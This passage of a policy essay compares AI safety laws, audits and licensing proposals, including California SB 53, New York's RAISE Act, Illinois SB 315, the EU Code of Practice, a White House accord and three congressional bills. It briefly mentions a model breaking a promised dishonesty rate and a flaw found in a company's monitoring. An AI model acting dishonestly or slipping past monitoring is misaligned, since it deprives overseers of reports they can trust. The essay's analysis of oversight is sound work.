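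The hardest objection is that an honest audit against a weak standard certifies very little. In Gujarat, auditors compared pollution readings with legal limits, such as 150 milligrams of soot and dust per cubic metre. An auditor judging whether OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk has no such limit to use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look beyond a company's own policies to regulations and industry best practice, but they admit that AI doesn't yet have generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria.

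An audit can still be useful before good standards exist. METR found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring without any numerical limit to test it against, and a public report on vague promises may push a company to make them more precise. But a company could advertise a clean compliance review as proof that its models are safe. The auditor should therefore state in its report which rule it applied and whether anyone has judged that rule strict enough.

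## Do AI laws and bills make the conditions binding?

An auditor needs a standard to measure a company against, and American states have mostly chosen the company's own published safety framework, which their laws make legally binding. That is a real change, but Congress went much further with the Bell companies in 1996.

### California's duty to keep a promise

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, according to *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. It took effect in January 2026. SB 53, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires large developers, defined as those whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year, to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework.

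The company has to explain in its framework how it sets capability thresholds, tests for them and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. The law sets no thresholds. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal draft, describes a yearly review of the framework and a duty to publish changes within 30 days. The company also publishes a report when it releases a new model. No official has to approve either document, so the company can start selling the model the day it publishes the report.

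If a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Only the attorney general can sue, so a campaign group that thinks a developer has broken its framework can only complain, whereas AT&T could take the FCC to court over Bell Atlantic's approval. The Midas Project's accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex is a good example of the disputes the law created, because it depends on the meaning of a sentence OpenAI itself wrote.

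Lawmakers softened the bill before passing it. According to a second analysis by the California Legislature, the amendments lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and dropped public disclosure of risk assessments for models used internally. The state's emergency office now gets confidential summaries of those assessments. Losing public disclosure is significant if Anthropic is right that misaligned models are more dangerous when used inside the company than when customers use them.

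Another amendment excused false statements made in good faith, provided they were also reasonable in the circumstances. The reasonableness requirement should keep careless statements like SBC's affidavits from being excused, because a company that never asked its own expert would have trouble calling its statement reasonable.

### Why the duty can reward a vague promise

xAI promised a dishonesty rate below 50%, and anyone who could read the model's test results could see that it had broken the promise. If it had promised to keep dishonesty "appropriately low", nobody could have proved a breach. A law that punishes broken promises therefore gives a company a reason to write the second kind.

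A precise promise can also earn a company its customers' trust. Suppose, for illustration, that this trust is worth $3 million and the company thinks there is a 10% chance that it will break the promise by accident. If the fine is $1 million, the expected cost is $100,000 and the precise promise is worth making. If the fine is $50 million, the expected cost is $5 million and the company does better with a vague promise. Raising the penalty is therefore not enough, because a higher fine makes companies more careful about promises they have already made but less willing to make precise ones. When someone else writes the condition, a higher fine only makes companies more careful to meet it.

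The $1 million fine is probably too small to do much of either. It is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company the duty covers. If skipping a safeguard saved $25 million, the attorney general would have to prove more than 25 violations to make that unprofitable. The fine's effect therefore depends heavily on how a court counts violations. It could count one for each broken promise, each model or each day. Minnesota's judge counted 26 violations in Qwest's twelve secret agreements.

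The law does limit vagueness somewhat. A company has to cover the listed subjects and cannot mislead the public about whether it is following its framework. It also has to explain material changes, so it can replace a number with an adjective only if it does so openly. But it can keep its more ambitious promises in a different document, as Anthropic has.

### New York and Illinois

New York nearly went further. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It also required audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection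 that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a framework and follow it, much as in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The governor's point about specificity was fair, but the amended law lets the companies decide most of the details.

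New York's law still has something that California's lacks, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). If that office required every framework to state measurable thresholds and name the test that would show a model had passed one, companies would lose much of the advantage of vague wording. The office's first rules, and probably a court ruling, will show whether it has the authority to go that far.

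Illinois adopted the audit requirement that New York had dropped. Its Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first state law to do so. The law takes effect in January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the audits do not begin until January 2028. The penalties match New York's.

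*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that auditors in Illinois will test companies against the companies' own standards. The law therefore requires the narrow compliance review that Homewood and colleagues proposed, and the developer still hires the reviewer. The review should catch a clear breach like xAI's, but it will do less about vague promises unless the auditor is willing to report that they are too vague to test. The law could require auditors to report this at almost no cost.

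### What Europe adds

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that may pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable systems. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so it must prove compliance another way.

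CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says a consensus is emerging around laws that make companies publish and implement safety frameworks. The Code fits that pattern but leaves less room for vague wording. Signatories must define measurable risk levels, and they may proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable under their own criteria. They must normally give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before releasing it. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a company cannot find a qualified one.

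The developer does not have to wait for the AI Office to agree with the report, so the model may already be on the market when the office finds a serious gap. The Commission can then fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers are much stronger than any American state's. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. An order to withdraw should work against a model that the company runs on its own computers, but it can do very little about weights that people have already downloaded.

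### A voluntary accord and an informal licence

The White House has relied on agreements. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and the president of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The accord has four layers of control: the company's own monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no new legal requirements, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

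The accord had no dates until December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor before any auditing has been done.

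The same administration has also been deciding, less openly, which models may go on sale. Its executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary testing before release and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing" (quoted in Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*). By July, the government had approved OpenAI's and Anthropic's most powerful models before their wide release, after a process that included threats of export controls. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) says this would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. A statement from the Office of Rep. Lieu, a Democrat, says the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities.

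Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is voluntary "in name only". The think tank often opposes the administration, but the facts support its claim here. The arrangement is the closest thing to conditional permission that American AI developers face, because the government can keep a valuable model off the market and can withdraw permission. But the administration reportedly completed its testing framework in August without publishing it. Secret conditions are harder to game than public ones, but outsiders can't check them, and a well-connected company may find them easier to satisfy.

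### Three bills with the power to block

Three proposals in Congress would give the government legal power to block dangerous advanced AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood in early December. All three would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models. None would override stronger state laws.

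Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. It relies on private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check developers. In the earlier July version, the government would license these bodies, and a violation could cost up to $1 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). At that rate, a month-long breach could cost about $30 million, more than the hypothetical $25 million saving.

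Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It also relies on private verifiers, and Hashim and colleagues regard it as a formal version of what the administration already does. Of the three, it is most like Section 271.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. The government could also limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or the inputs used to develop a model. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

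That delay is a serious weakness, given that OpenAI released Astra and then abandoned the launch of its first successor within a month. But an evaluator that started work before it had staff would be little better. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a different federal blueprint, under which the requirement to test models would bind only to the extent that the testing agency had the people and tools to keep up with releases.

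| Instrument | Who writes the conditions | Who checks | Approval before release? | Cost of a breach | Can the government withdraw permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer | Attorney general, afterwards | No | Up to $1 million per violation | It gives none |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer, subject to state rules | New state office; attorney general | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | It gives none |
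| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Hired auditor from 2028; attorney general | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | It gives none |
| EU AI Act and Code | The developer, within the Code's outline | AI Office | No, but a report is normally due first | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | The Commission can order a recall |
| White House Accord | The companies and the White House | Internal team, hired auditor, board committee | No | Nothing fixed | It gives none |
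| Informal federal review | The administration, in private | Federal agencies | In practice, for leading models | Threat of export controls | Yes, by export law |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal standards | Private verifiers | No | The government could block the model | It could block a model |
| MONITOR Act | Federal regulator | Private verifiers | Yes | No release | It could block a model |
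| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Federal government | Government evaluators inside the company | Tests come first, with a power to block | No release; liability to third parties | It could block a model |

### A bank that could not grow

Limits on growth have a precedent in banking. On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo, then among the largest American banks, from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in total assets. Under pressure to meet sales targets, the bank's staff had opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorised. Wells Fargo could carry on with its existing business, so the order did not hurt customers the way closing the bank would have.

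To get the cap lifted, Wells Fargo had to write plans for stronger board oversight and better risk control, get the Federal Reserve to accept them, carry them out, and have an outside firm review the result. The Federal Reserve's governors would then decide whether to lift the cap. The original timetable called for the first outside review by the end of September 2018. The governors lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, seven years and four months after imposing it, and left other parts of the order in force.

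A cap costs a firm more when the business it misses is more valuable, as a refused permission does and a fine does not. Wells Fargo could not end the cap by making a single payment or by waiting for the regulator to give up. Other requirements stayed in force after the cap was lifted, which also gave the Federal Reserve some protection against backsliding.

Outsiders cannot tell whether seven years was the right length, because bank examinations are confidential. The bank may have been slow to reform, or the regulator may have asked for more than it needed. The case does show that a regulator can refuse a powerful company for years when it has its own staff examining the company and a clear limit to enforce.

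The limit was clear because accountants know how to measure a bank's assets. Nobody has a comparable measure of an AI model's capabilities, and a company that wanted to grow faster could argue about which test to use. The SAFE AI Act's alternative, a limit on inputs such as computing power, would be easier to enforce. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power, so a company could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

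### The case against approval before release

Regulators get blamed for approving harmful products, but hardly anyone notices the people who would have benefited from products they refused. They therefore tend to be slow and to refuse too much. Delay raised telephone customers' long-distance bills, and it could do more harm in AI, where a new model may be out of date within months. If a developer replaces its best model every six months, a 90-day review takes up half the time before each model is replaced. Some of the lost uses would be protective, such as finding software flaws before criminals do.

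Whether a review is worthwhile depends on how likely a disaster is. Suppose a review costs the public $100 million in delayed benefits, and an unsafe model would do $100 billion of damage. A review that always caught the unsafe model would be worthwhile if the chance of a disaster were above 1 in 1,000. If the review caught only half of them, the chance would have to be above 1 in 500. Nobody knows the probability well enough to say whether a given model is above or below those thresholds. That favours reviewing only models with substantially new abilities, and starting the work before the developer applies, as New York did with Bell Atlantic. A deadline would also help, but the law has to specify what happens if the regulator misses it. If a missed deadline counts as approval, models will be approved without a full review whenever the regulator has too few staff to finish in time.

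Licences also tend to protect the companies that already have them. A large developer can afford lawyers and auditors, and it can help write standards that suit its own methods. OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, which made smaller companies suspicious. Revenue thresholds partly address this problem, since a start-up with revenue below $500 million escapes the heaviest duties in California and New York. A basic audit also costs little compared with training a frontier model. But established companies can still influence the standards. The telephone checklist offers little reassurance that AI licences would avoid this problem, because Congress designed that checklist to help newcomers.

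An American rule that delays American companies also gives developers in other countries time to catch up, and a foreign government that wants a dangerous model will not seek American approval. A country can apply its rules to anyone who sells there, as the European Union does, but this leaves out developers who do not need that market. The best reply to the concern about delay is that a company waiting for approval to release one model could continue its research and train the next. This reply is much weaker for the SAFE AI Act, which would also cover internal use, where AI speeds up research.

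Anyone can copy a model with openly published weights, change it and remove its safeguards, and a regime that binds only the companies that apply for permission will never reach the copies. This is a reason to check American models before their developers publish the weights, because no one can revoke the permission afterwards. Prior approval offers no protection against weights published abroad, so governments will need other defences, such as fixing vulnerable software.

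American constitutional law raises a problem for conditional permission that better drafting may not solve. Courts presume that requiring official permission before publication, known as a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption source code was speech and that the government's export licences for it were a prior restraint, although the full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor had to carry the burden of proof and get a prompt decision from a court. Conditional permission works by putting the burden of proof on the firm, so a regime that had to follow *Freedman* would lose its main advantage.

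The usual answer is that a model performs actions as well as expressing ideas, and that the government may regulate what a product does. This is convincing for a service that can attack computer networks on request, but less so for weights posted online, which look more like publishing. The legal risk is therefore greatest for open weights, where approval in advance would be most useful.

Even a lawful system could be abused. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in May 2026 that a regulatory choke point would become "a tool of political power" for whichever administration inherited it. The same risk is a good reason to worry about the present informal system, which has no published criteria. A statute with written standards, reasons for each refusal and a right of appeal would be harder to misuse.

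### Do binding rules have to be prescriptive?

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, has made a careful case for a lighter approach. He generally prefers rules that do not dictate technical methods, because the science of AI safety is immature and a law requiring today's tests could force companies to keep using them after better ones appear. He and the law professor Kevin Frazier argued that the administration had no authority to make vetting compulsory. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) proposed instead that developers voluntarily share a model with the government a few weeks before release if it has substantially new abilities.

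The legal point is about the president's existing powers, which Congress could change. The technical point is stronger, because Anthropic's best tests for automated research have already saturated, so a law that listed particular tests would probably become outdated quickly.

Voluntary sharing also has a weakness, since a company can stop. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted the government to set mandatory standards and require independent audits. Industry groups object that compulsory audits threaten trade secrets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that NetChoice, which represents technology companies, objected to an earlier federal draft for this reason. The case for a voluntary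 system has also weakened since May, because the one the administration set up in June soon came with threats of export controls.

A law can avoid the prescriptive rules that Ball objects to without letting the company judge its own compliance. The parity standard let the Bell companies choose their computers and procedures, but it bound them because the FCC decided whether they had met it. A law with a "sufficiently minimize" standard could likewise let the developer choose its methods and have someone else decide whether they are sufficient.
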